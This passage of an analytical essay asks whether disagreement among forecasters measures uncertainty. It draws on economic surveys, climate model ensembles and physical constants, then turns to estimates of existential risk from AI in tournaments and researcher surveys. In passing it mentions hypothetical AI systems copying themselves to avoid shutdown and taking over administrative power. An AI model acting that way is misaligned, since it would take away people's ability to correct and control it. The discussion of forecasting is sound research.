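All the forecasters are aiming at the same outcome, so the gap between two forecasts depends only on the gap between their errors. The shared part cancels, because (λ + ε<sub>1</sub>) − (λ + ε<sub>2</sub>) = ε<sub>1</sub> − ε<sub>2</sub>. The variance of the forecasts around their own average therefore reflects only the individual parts. Its expected value is the average variance of the individual errors, provided that we divide the sum of the squared distances by *n* − 1, as statisticians usually do for a sample. Putting disagreement in place of that term gives

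average uncertainty = disagreement + variance of shared shocks

If forecasters' individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their forecasts will have a spread of about 0.5, however large the shocks that affect them all equally. If those shared shocks have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, a forecaster's total uncertainty is √(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.54, and the spread approximates it well. If the shared shocks have a standard deviation of 3 points, the total is 3.04, about six times the spread.

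Lahiri and Sheng expected disagreement to be a usable proxy for uncertainty in calm periods and at short horizons, when little can happen that would surprise everybody, and a worse one in volatile periods and at long horizons. Data from 1969 to 2007 from the same American survey, now called the Survey of Professional Forecasters, supported both predictions.

The prediction about horizons fits the earlier figures badly, since Zarnowitz and Lambros found the largest gap just before the end of the year. Part of that gap may come from the questionnaire. Its intervals were one percentage point wide, and the researchers discarded 116 replies that put all the probability on one interval. A respondent who split their probability evenly between two neighbouring intervals would have had a standard deviation of 0.58, however sure they were. But the average reply was wider than that, and respondents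 seem to have narrowed their distributions very little as the year went on. The evidence that disagreement misleads in volatile times is firmer than that about horizons.

At the longest horizon for GNP, the spread was wider than the average forecaster's own uncertainty, 1.11 against 0.98. Under Lahiri and Sheng's equation this would require a negative variance, which is impossible, so one of the equation's assumptions must have failed. The forecasters may have been too sure of themselves, or some may have been persistently optimistic and others persistently pessimistic without considering that their outlook might be wrong. A spread can therefore be wider than the uncertainty people report and still leave out everything they have all overlooked.

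### Disagreement in the euro area

The European Central Bank has run a similar survey of about 60 forecasters since 1999. Its questions reach up to five years ahead, and its record includes the financial crisis. The worst one-year growth forecast in *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, by Binder, McElroy and Sheng, dates from the last quarter of 2008. The average forecast was growth of 1.2%, but output fell by 5.5%. The forecasters had not been especially unsure. Their individual distributions had an average variance of 0.3, or a standard deviation of about 0.55 percentage points, so the average forecast missed by about 12 standard deviations.

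The forecasters' reported uncertainty rose only once the recession was well under way, and it stayed high after their errors had shrunk. Disagreement jumped too, but it soon fell back. This is a reason for caution about judging disagreement by people's reported uncertainty, as most of these studies do.

Binder and colleagues also found that average uncertainty nearly always increases as the forecast horizon lengthens, while disagreement may rise, fall or do both. In the third quarter of 2009, one-year forecasts of growth had a variance of 0.61 across forecasters, but five-year forecasts had a variance of only 0.07. Most forecasters expected growth to have returned to about 1.8% by then, though they almost certainly knew no more about 2014 than about 2010.

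Uncertainty one and two years ahead explained between 85% and 91% of the changes in uncertainty five years ahead. For disagreement, the figures were 54% for unemployment, 36% for inflation and 5% for growth. Disagreement about next year's growth is therefore almost no guide to disagreement about growth five years ahead.

Glas (2020), in *Five dimensions of the uncertainty–disagreement linkage*, examined the same survey for 1999 to 2018 and concluded that disagreement is generally a poor proxy for uncertainty. The strength of the link depended on the variable, the horizon, the statistic used to measure dispersion, and whether disagreement was calculated from forecasters' best guesses or from the averages of their distributions. The link was also weaker when Glas looked separately at the years before and after the start of the Great Recession. This suggests that much of it arose because both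 measures were low before the crisis and higher afterwards, and less of it because they moved together from quarter to quarter.

Even the average of forecasters' own uncertainty depends partly on who answers. Rich and Tracy (*A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, 2018) followed individual euro-area forecasters and found large, persistent differences in how unsure they were. Binder and colleagues list an earlier paper by Rich and Tracy among several that caution against using disagreement in place of uncertainty.

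Krueger and Nolte (2016), in *Disagreement versus uncertainty*, found that the spread of American forecasts can help predict the whole distribution of future outcomes. It worked well in a simple one-parameter model that used changes in the spread over time, while more elaborate uses risked fitting noise in the data. So a spread may be informative even when it has the wrong width, but an analyst needs past outcomes to correct the width. If those outcomes had missed the average forecast by about three times the spread, for example, the analyst could triple the current spread.

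Besides uncertainty, disagreement can indicate whether a forecast is too high or too low. In *Reading the Room with AI*, Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026) studied the minutes of the committee that sets American interest rates, using an index of disagreement expressed in the discussion but not in the vote. Adding the index to a model built on 123 economic series reduced the model's forecasting loss for growth by 4.1% over 70 quarters. Most of the improvement was in the centre of the distribution. When this disagreement was high, growth tended to exceed what the public data implied, and when it was low, growth tended to fall short. An analyst who saw high disagreement would therefore have done better to raise the growth forecast than to widen it. This result may be fragile, since one of the study's two other measures of disagreement did not reproduce it and the other did so only in part.

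### Agreement that comes from old information

People can agree without knowing much if their information is old. Two people want to know the level of a river that rises and falls around a long-run average. If one looked at it yesterday and the other three days ago, they will often give different answers, because the river may have changed in between. If they both last looked many months ago, even two weeks apart, they will give nearly the same answer, because the long-run average is the best estimate either can make.

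Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, work this out for a quantity that moves towards its average by a fixed proportion each period and also receives a random shock. The forecasters are perfectly rational, share the same correct model, and differ only in when they last saw the quantity. If its long-run variance is *S*<sup>2</sup> and a fraction ρ of any departure from the average remains after one period, a forecaster whose information is *a* periods old has an uncertainty of

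*S*<sup>2</sup>(1 − ρ<sup>2*a*</sup>)

As the information ages, this rises towards *S*<sup>2</sup>. Two forecasters whose information is *m* and *m* + *g* periods old will have an expected squared disagreement of

*S*<sup>2</sup>ρ<sup>2*m*</sup>(1 − ρ<sup>2*g*</sup>)

If the gap *g* stays the same while both observations get older, this shrinks towards zero. The table uses a ρ of 0.85 and random shocks with a standard deviation of 1, as in the paper's simulation, and keeps the forecasters two periods apart.

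| Age of the two forecasters' information | Typical gap between their forecasts | Standard deviation of each forecaster's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 periods | 1.12 | 1.00 and 1.50 |
| 5 and 7 periods | 0.58 | 1.70 and 1.80 |
| 15 and 17 periods | 0.11 | 1.89 and 1.89 |

In the last row, the forecasters know almost nothing about the current state and agree almost perfectly, which Shrestha and colleagues call *stale consensus*. The same arithmetic applies to long-range forecasts, because predicting a quantity 15 periods ahead is the same problem as estimating its present value from an observation 15 periods old. Stale consensus could explain some of the agreement among euro-area forecasters about growth five years ahead.

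Disagreement collapses only if the quantity returns to a known average. If each shock is permanent, as in a random walk, disagreement stays the same as the information ages, but uncertainty grows without limit, so the spread still becomes a shrinking share of it. More generally, Shrestha and colleagues show that the expected squared disagreement between two such forecasters equals the extra squared error of the one with the older information. The disagreement therefore measures what only one of them knows and leaves out what neither knows.

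The paper is purely theoretical, but American consumers sometimes show a similar combination of agreement and uncertainty. In *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty*, Gambetti, Korobilis and colleagues (2023) built an index of disagreement from monthly interviews in which people say whether business conditions are better or worse. The index is highest when the two answers are equally common. From 1978 to 2020, it tended to fall when common measures of economic uncertainty rose, and consumers disagreed less in recessions. Large and lasting declines in industrial production and employment followed when uncertainty rose and disagreement fell, but not when both rose. However, the index records only direction, so it misses any disagreement about how much worse business is getting among consumers who all say it is getting worse, and that disagreement may be large.

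### Seven AI advisers

Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, tested whether a company that asks several AI systems for advice can treat their agreement as a sign that they are right. The test used investment forecasts from iPulse AI, a research platform with which Ramdowar is affiliated. The seven "advisers" were sets of instructions for versions of Google's Gemini model, each describing a different way of analysing investments. They had forecast the returns of 232 assets, mostly shares, over about three months, in four batches issued between April and July 2026, for a total of 928 outcomes.

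When Ramdowar sorted the forecasts by how much the advisers disagreed, the average error in the quarter with the most disagreement was twice that in the quarter with the least. But the same pattern appeared in the errors of a rule that always predicts no change in price and so doesn't use the advisers' forecasts.

| Disagreement among the advisers | Average error of their mean forecast (percentage points) | Average error of predicting no change (percentage points) |
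|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Second quarter | 13.14 | 13.09 |
| Third quarter | 16.10 | 15.81 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 |

The advisers had disagreed most about assets with volatile prices, which are hard for anyone to predict. Their agreement indicated which questions were easy, but there was no clear sign that they answered those questions better than a rule that ignores their forecasts. Past volatility identified the easy questions more accurately. The average error was 10.31 points for the quarter of assets with the least disagreement and 7.97 for the quarter with the lowest volatility, though this advantage almost disappears without the first batch.

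Agreement about whether a price would rise or fall also looked useful, but this depended on how the low-agreement cases were scored. When at least six advisers predicted the same direction, the direction of their mean forecast was right 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. In those low-agreement cases, however, the most common predicted direction was right 54% of the time. Predicting that every price would rise was right 51% of the time.

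The test has limits. The advisers' forecasts were small, with half within about 3 points of zero, so their errors could not differ much from those of the no-change rule. The four batches also covered overlapping months, so one market-wide shock could have affected most of the results. Still, any claim about disagreement and error should have to pass a comparison with a simple rule. The comparison also depends on having many questions. Knowing that wide disagreement goes with harder questions lets someone rank 232 assets, but it does not determine how wide the distribution for any one asset should be.

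### Climate models and the place of the truth

Climate scientists face a version of the problem in which the forecasters are computer models. Research institutes run their own models under the same assumptions and collect the results in an *ensemble*. To turn an ensemble into a probability distribution, a scientist has to decide how its members relate to the truth.

Each model may equal the truth plus an independent error, as in the account that treats people's answers as random errors. Or the truth may be like one more member of the ensemble, drawn from the same distribution as the models. In that case, adding models gives a better picture of the distribution, but the truth could still be anywhere in it.

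Suppose 24 models predict an average of 3 degrees of future warming, with a standard deviation of 0.7 degrees. On the first reading, the uncertainty about the truth is 0.7/√24, or 0.14 degrees, and the warming will probably be between 2.7 and 3.3 degrees. On the second, the uncertainty is 0.7 × √(1 + 1/24), or 0.71 degrees, and the range is about 1.6 to 4.4 degrees, five times as wide.

James Annan and Julia Hargreaves tested the two readings against observations in *Reliability of the CMIP3 Ensemble* (2010). They used a *rank histogram*, which records where each observation ranks among the models' values for the same location. With 24 models, there are 25 possible ranks. If the truth is like one more member, every rank should be equally common, and the nine middle ranks should contain 36% of the observations. If the models scatter independently and evenly around the truth, those ranks should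 contain about 94%, because the number of models that are too high would vary like the number of heads in 24 coin flips.

The ensemble of models was incompatible with the first reading and fitted the second rather well. If anything, its spread was slightly too wide, and it had some modest biases. This is the best evidence in any of these fields for using a spread directly as a probability distribution.

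If the truth and the models are all independent draws from one distribution, each model's error is its own draw minus the truth. The truth is the same for all the models and contributes half of the variance of each error, so any two errors have a correlation of exactly one half. At that correlation, the spread of a large group matches the uncertainty of its average. Climate models were not guaranteed to have this correlation, and Annan and Hargreaves could find out only by comparing the models with observations.

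The observations also described the present climate, which the model builders already knew and could use to improve their models. An ensemble whose spread is about right for today's temperatures and rainfall might be too narrow for a much warmer world if a process that matters only there is missing from every model.

### The record on physical constants

Physicists who measure a constant of nature report an error range along with the value. They can estimate the random error by repeating the measurement. The rest comes from faults in the apparatus or the theory behind it, which affect every repetition equally, so estimating its size is partly a matter of judgement. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements and recommended values with later, much more accurate ones, and found that the reported errors had been consistently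 too small.

Agreement between laboratories would have misled a reader in 1941 about the speed of light. That year the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the available measurements and recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. Several experiments from the preceding years had produced results near that figure. The accepted value today is about 299,792, so his recommendation was off by four times its stated error.

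One explanation is that experimenters look harder for mistakes when a result is surprising than when it matches earlier work. Results could then agree more closely without becoming more accurate. Henrion and Fischhoff also noted that their results resembled psychologists' finding that people generally make their probability distributions too narrow.

Physicists had controlled experiments, a stable quantity and strong reasons to get the error right. People estimating the risk of an unprecedented event are unlikely to estimate their error better. But the result is about the error range each scientist reports, and an answer of 5% or 95% to a yes-or-no question has no separate error range that a reader could double.

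### From repeated outcomes to a single event

Disagreement among forecasters doesn't measure the error they share, whether or not outcomes are known. Where outcomes are known, they show that shared error is often large, even in fields where people have every chance to learn from their mistakes. But past errors don't show which way to correct a new forecast, because their direction varies. Forecasters expected too little inflation in the 1970s and too much growth in 2008.

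These fields' corrections are harder to transfer to the six-premise argument. Economists can estimate the variance of shared shocks from decades of quarterly figures, climate scientists can rank observations from all over the globe, and physicists can wait for a better instrument. The six-premise argument will have one outcome, which will be weak evidence about which forecaster was right. If there has been no catastrophe by 2070, the result will favour a forecast of 5% over one of 30% by odds of 0.95 to 0.70, or about 1.4 to one.

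The kind of question also matters, because adding disagreement to individual uncertainty, as economists do for growth, makes no difference for a yes-or-no event. An economist can give a best guess for growth and, separately, a width around it. For a yes-or-no event, a probability *p* already fixes the variance at *p*(1 − *p*). If ten people all say 50%, each has a variance of 0.25 and there is no disagreement. If five say 5% and five say 95%, each has a variance of 0.0475 and the variance between their answers is 0.2025, which again adds up to 0.25. The total is the same because it depends only on the average answer, which is 50% in both cases.

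An analyst who wants to use the spread to widen a distribution therefore has to apply it to another quantity, such as the unknown probability of a premise. None of these records includes a test of spread in estimates of such a probability, because economists compared inflation forecasts with actual inflation, and Annan and Hargreaves compared modelled temperatures with observed ones.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe also differ from the cases of false agreement because the forecasters disagree. There is no long-run average of AI catastrophes to fall back on, so people with little specific information about 2070 must rely on something else, and they may each choose something different. Economists see this to some extent in their longest forecasts. Binder and colleagues cite work suggesting that disagreement at the longest horizons reflects different views of the fundamentals, such as how fast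 an economy can grow. They also cite work that uses the pattern of disagreement across horizons to separate differences in priors from differences in how people interpret news. That approach needs the same people's answers at several horizons and some account of what they were thinking.

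## What the spread among AI risk forecasters consists of

The Forecasting Research Institute has run several studies of why informed people disagree about AI catastrophe. From June to October 2022 it held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. Participants read background material, gave reasons for their probabilities and could earn money by persuading one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

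### Disagreement between groups and within them

The AI experts thought human extinction from AI much more likely than the superforecasters did, especially in the near future.

| AI causes human extinction by | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Individuals within each group differed far more than the group medians did. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the question about 2100, the highest probability was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most of this spread is hard to see on an ordinary chart, because half of the answers lie between 0% and 0.38%, and one in ten thousand looks the same as one in a trillion. On a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten, those two probabilities are eight steps apart. Thorstad's total of 0.00002% was an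 extreme outlier among Carlsmith's reviewers. It would not have been in the lowest tenth of the superforecasters' answers, though he was estimating a somewhat different risk.

The scale also affects which group seems more divided. The middle half of the 29 AI experts gave answers between 0.25% and 12% for 2100, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. The experts disagreed more in percentage points, but the superforecasters seem to have disagreed more on the logarithmic scale, although two of the experts were far below the other experts.

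The scale that matters depends on how an analyst averages the answers. If ten of the 88 superforecasters lowered their answers from one in a million to one in ten trillion, the linear pool would hardly change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall by a factor of six. An analyst who uses the geometric mean therefore needs to know whether forecasters who give answers near zero mean their exact figures.

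### What new information could change

If the spread came mainly from people knowing different things, it should shrink when they share what they know. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that eleven "concerned" participants, all domain experts, worked for eight weeks with eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

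The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each median changed by a fifth of its starting value, but the concerned group's change was 250 times as large in percentage points. Many participants did not attribute their changes of mind to the other side's arguments.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change what people on either side believe about the long-term risk. On average, learning the answer to one of the best cruxes due to be resolved by 2030 would close about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. For at least half of the participants in each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

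One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would respond to real demonstrations. If no such ability appeared after years of progress, the concerned group would worry less.

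The 5% figure describes a single question, so it doesn't limit how much of the gap all the evidence up to 2030 could close. Answers to several questions together might close more, but the institute couldn't add up their effects because it didn't know how the answers were related. The participants were also predicting their own reactions and may have misjudged them. The study therefore traces a small part of the gap to short-term expectations, but it doesn't show that all the rest comes from priors.

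The conditional-trees study produced 75 questions from interviews, and its results show how hard it is to find informative ones. McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how it would change their probability that AI reduces the human population below 5,000 by 2100. They scored the questions by the expected change in belief, so an event that would greatly change a forecaster's belief still scored low if the forecaster thought it almost impossible. The highest-scoring question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, scored 6.3% of the possible maximum. The second-highest, about whether AI systems would take over administrative power by 2030, for instance by stopping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, scored 3.6%.

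Popular AI questions on forecasting sites scored much lower, at most 0.28%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. A forecaster who follows only the most popular questions will therefore learn little about extinction risk, and two such forecasters could agree on all of those questions and still disagree widely about extinction.

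The superforecasters mostly wanted evidence of concrete harm, while the experts also wanted evidence about how capable AI becomes and whether anybody manages to align it. The adversarial collaboration found a similar difference, which suggests that the two sides have different priors about what such evidence would show. These findings are limited, however. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed only concerned experts and sceptical superforecasters, so they could not separate a person's view of the risk from training or forecasting skill, and participants made some of the forecasts very quickly.

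Near-term results have not shown who is right about the long term. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so near-term errors partly cancelled out, but nobody knows whether errors about extinction do.

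The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months before the survey of April and May 2026. If artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The two groups' views on catastrophe may not have converged, since people can agree on the date and still disagree about what happens next.

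### Different expectations about how the world changes

The sceptics and the concerned group also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

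The concerned group's odds of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 200 times the sceptics'. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked instead about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the medians were 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, so the concerned group's odds were only 1.6 times as high. Part of the original gap must come from the period or from what counts as a catastrophe, but the broader question changed both, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

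The participants also started from different views of the world. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group noted that humans had often driven less intelligent species to extinction, and expected humanity to be in similar danger once AI was much more capable. The two groups also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everybody and how well society would respond to the danger. No amount of data about a current AI system would directly settle which historical comparison is better.

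The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the institute described as part of a broader difference in worldview. One reader of its summary objected that nobody knew whether the concerned group reasoned this way about other subjects. Another suggested that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory, while sceptics can point to the historical record. If so, the disagreement about AI may have caused the difference in reasoning rather than resulted from it.

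The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, though a third reader noticed a possible exception. The concerned group began its own summary with the claim that humanity's survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely, but the sceptics left this claim out when they summarised the concerned position. Soares and Carlsmith disagree on this point, so some of the gap between the groups may come from different models of the problem.

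Different priors seem to explain most of this gap better than different information does. By Aumann's theorem, different information can't fully explain a disagreement that persists after so much discussion. But the study does not measure how much of the gap comes from priors, and some of it may come from group loyalty, personality or stubbornness. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that the eleven judgements on each side were not independent.

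### The wording of the question

The surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, are a cleaner test of how wording affects answers because they assign different versions of a question at random. The answers to two versions should differ only because of wording and chance. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that the surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, all of whom had published at leading AI venues.

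One version of the question is about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second is about the probability of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and a third is about the next 100 years. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for the first version and 10% for the second. These medians are inconsistent, since losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome.

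The effect of wording is small compared with the spread among people who saw the same words. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that answers from the 1,321 researchers who saw the general version in 2023 had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. If the version about control had raised the average answer by 5 points among the quarter of respondents who saw it, the wording would account for about 1% of the variance in the combined answers.

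Wording had a far larger effect on dates in the 2024 survey, whose results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that researchers thought it 50% likely that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For full automation of every occupation, the corresponding year was 2098. The survey's organizers didn't know why the answers were 56 years apart, though differences in definition may explain part of the gap.

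The largest effect of wording comes from a test run alongside the 2022 tournament. Members of the public gave a median estimate of 5% for the total risk of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When the question first gave examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was one in 30 million, which is lower by a factor of 1.5 million.

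A 5% answer in a survey might tell us very little if AI researchers reacted in the same way, but in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace doubts that they do. Somebody who means 0.0001% but wants a whole number would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%, and many researchers gave answers well above 10%. Those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than the rest, although they had presumably had more time to notice such a mistake. These are good reasons to doubt that the whole distribution is a million times too high, but they are weaker for answers near zero. A change of format could turn 1% into one in a million without much affecting the median.

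Forecasters may interpret the same question differently. AI Impacts can't tell how much of the probability people give is for literal extinction and how much is for other forms of disempowerment. Forecasters may also assume different amounts of work on safety. With an asteroid, one can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to prevent it. AI has no equally clear baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of building products. One person might give 5%, assuming governments will respond well, and another 30%, assuming they won't, even though the two might agree on the risk in each case.

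The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path, and the average expert said 23%. A report on the panel at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. That was a misinterpretation, because someone who was sure that progress would be slower could also have answered 23% if they expected some colleagues to disagree. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to a reader's note with its *Introducing LEAP*.

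### Rounded and careless answers

Carelessness cannot explain most of the gap in the adversarial collaboration, whose participants typically worked for dozens of hours and could explain the opposing view. It more plausibly explains some answers to short surveys, such as the 42 responses behind *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. The AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes and covers many subjects, so few respondents can have estimated the probability of extinction very carefully.

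Many people choose round numbers, which can make a median change abruptly. In the 2024 survey, the median for the general question was 10%, double the figure for 2023, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Portfolio also reports that, across the three versions of the question combined, 51% of 1,489 researchers answered 10% or more. If about 15 of that 51% had answered 5% instead, the combined median would have been below 10%. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that researchers had become twice as worried.

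A researcher could measure how much of the spread is noise by asking people the same question twice before they learn anything new. Kauk did something similar with AI systems, asking each of 241 language models the general question five times at each available level of reasoning. Stable differences between the models and settings accounted for about 54% of the variance in single answers, and variation between repetitions accounted for the rest. People may be more or less consistent than that, and the surveys' totals don't show which.

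### Who gets asked

The spread also depends on whom researchers invite. Researchers chose participants for the adversarial collaboration because they disagreed, and found the concerned ones through Open Philanthropy staff and the effective altruism community, which is particularly interested in existential risk. The gap of about 20 points resulted partly from that choice and does not measure how common either view is. In February 2026, the 59 people who answered a survey at a summit for people working on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction by 2100, far above either group in the tournament.

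AI Impacts invites every author it can contact from six venues, so it doesn't select people for their opinions, but the researchers it invites decide whether to take part. In 2023, 15% took part, and in 2024 about 10% did. With a response rate of 10%, the finding that half of the respondents gave a risk of at least 10% is, on its own, compatible with anywhere from 5% to 95% of all the invited researchers giving such an answer.

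AI Impacts offers indirect evidence that the real bias is much smaller. The invitation did not mention risk, and in 2023 about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, the median was still 5%. Worried researchers are therefore unlikely to have produced the headline figure by volunteering in large numbers.

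But that check concerns the median, and a sample could have the right median with the wrong spread. Women were about a third less likely than average to take part, and they generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, so the survey probably overstates the spread slightly, though women were only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses, and nobody knows whether including more of them would widen or narrow the spread.

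Another panel gave much higher figures, but to a different question. In a study led from MIT, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they judged 18 of these more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The tournament's AI experts had put extinction by the same year at 0.02%. Most of the contrast may come from the study's definition of a catastrophe, which was more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Nobody can tell how much comes from the choice of experts without putting both questions to both panels.

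An analyst can also easily choose respondents who agree. The answers from Kauk's 241 models had a median of 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their standard deviation was 4.6 points, a fifth of the researchers'. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, along with choices made in training. An analyst who treated the models as respondents would get a much narrower distribution without learning anything about the risk.

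Many individual researchers were also unsure. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 68% of researchers in the 2023 survey thought good outcomes from very capable AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. An optimist and a pessimist may therefore hold fairly similar views.

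These findings cannot be added up to account for the whole spread. The 5% from a crux is a share of the gap between two selected groups, while the 1% from wording is a share of the variance among researchers. The factor of 1.5 million comes from members of the public answering a question about extinction from any cause. A full breakdown would require following one group through different wordings, repeated questions and new evidence.

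### Whether policy can rest on these probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think the spread shows that forecasters lack a sound basis for their estimates. They point out that an AI expert at the 75th percentile in the 2022 tournament gave a probability at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the 25th. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom has to be able to justify the probability behind its decision, though they don't object to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity.

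In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to use the frequency of similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar enough to human extinction from AI has happened. The second is to derive the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can use the number of small asteroids and the physics of impacts to estimate the risk from large ones, but no comparable theory exists for technological progress and government. The third is personal judgement, which might deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record.

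Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show how well a forecaster estimates very small probabilities. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is identical except for never forecasting below 1%. If the two answered separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. So many are needed because only one question in a hundred would have a true probability below 1%, and the cautious forecaster's error on those would be small.

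Exaggeration is easier to detect than that example suggests, because hardly any of its questions concern rare events. If someone accurately gave each of 500 unrelated events a 1% probability, there would be less than a 1% chance that none of them happened. Researchers could therefore test people on long lists of unlikely events. A good result would still not show that the same skill applies to AI, and this is the stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They compare relying on such a record to trusting a successful election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

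Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high overall. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging the estimates would not remove this shared error. They acknowledge that there are also reasons to expect underestimates, but find them less persuasive and think those who want restrictive policies should bear the burden of proof.

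Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and replied that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. The reader seems right, because a spread from nearly zero to nearly one may be a reason not to rely on any particular number, but it can't justify acting as if the lowest one were correct.

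Grace replies that governments have to guess. Whether they regulate a technology or rush it, they are betting on how large its benefits and harms will be, and many fairly well-informed guesses are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. The surveys also disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction. Grace doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable, and says they should often lead to urgent further analysis instead of action based on the exact figures.

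Narayanan and Kapoor say that if policymakers trust the forecasts at all, they should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because research in other fields has found that trained forecasters outperform specialists. But the two groups did about equally well on the first 38 tournament questions to be resolved, which gives that advice little support.
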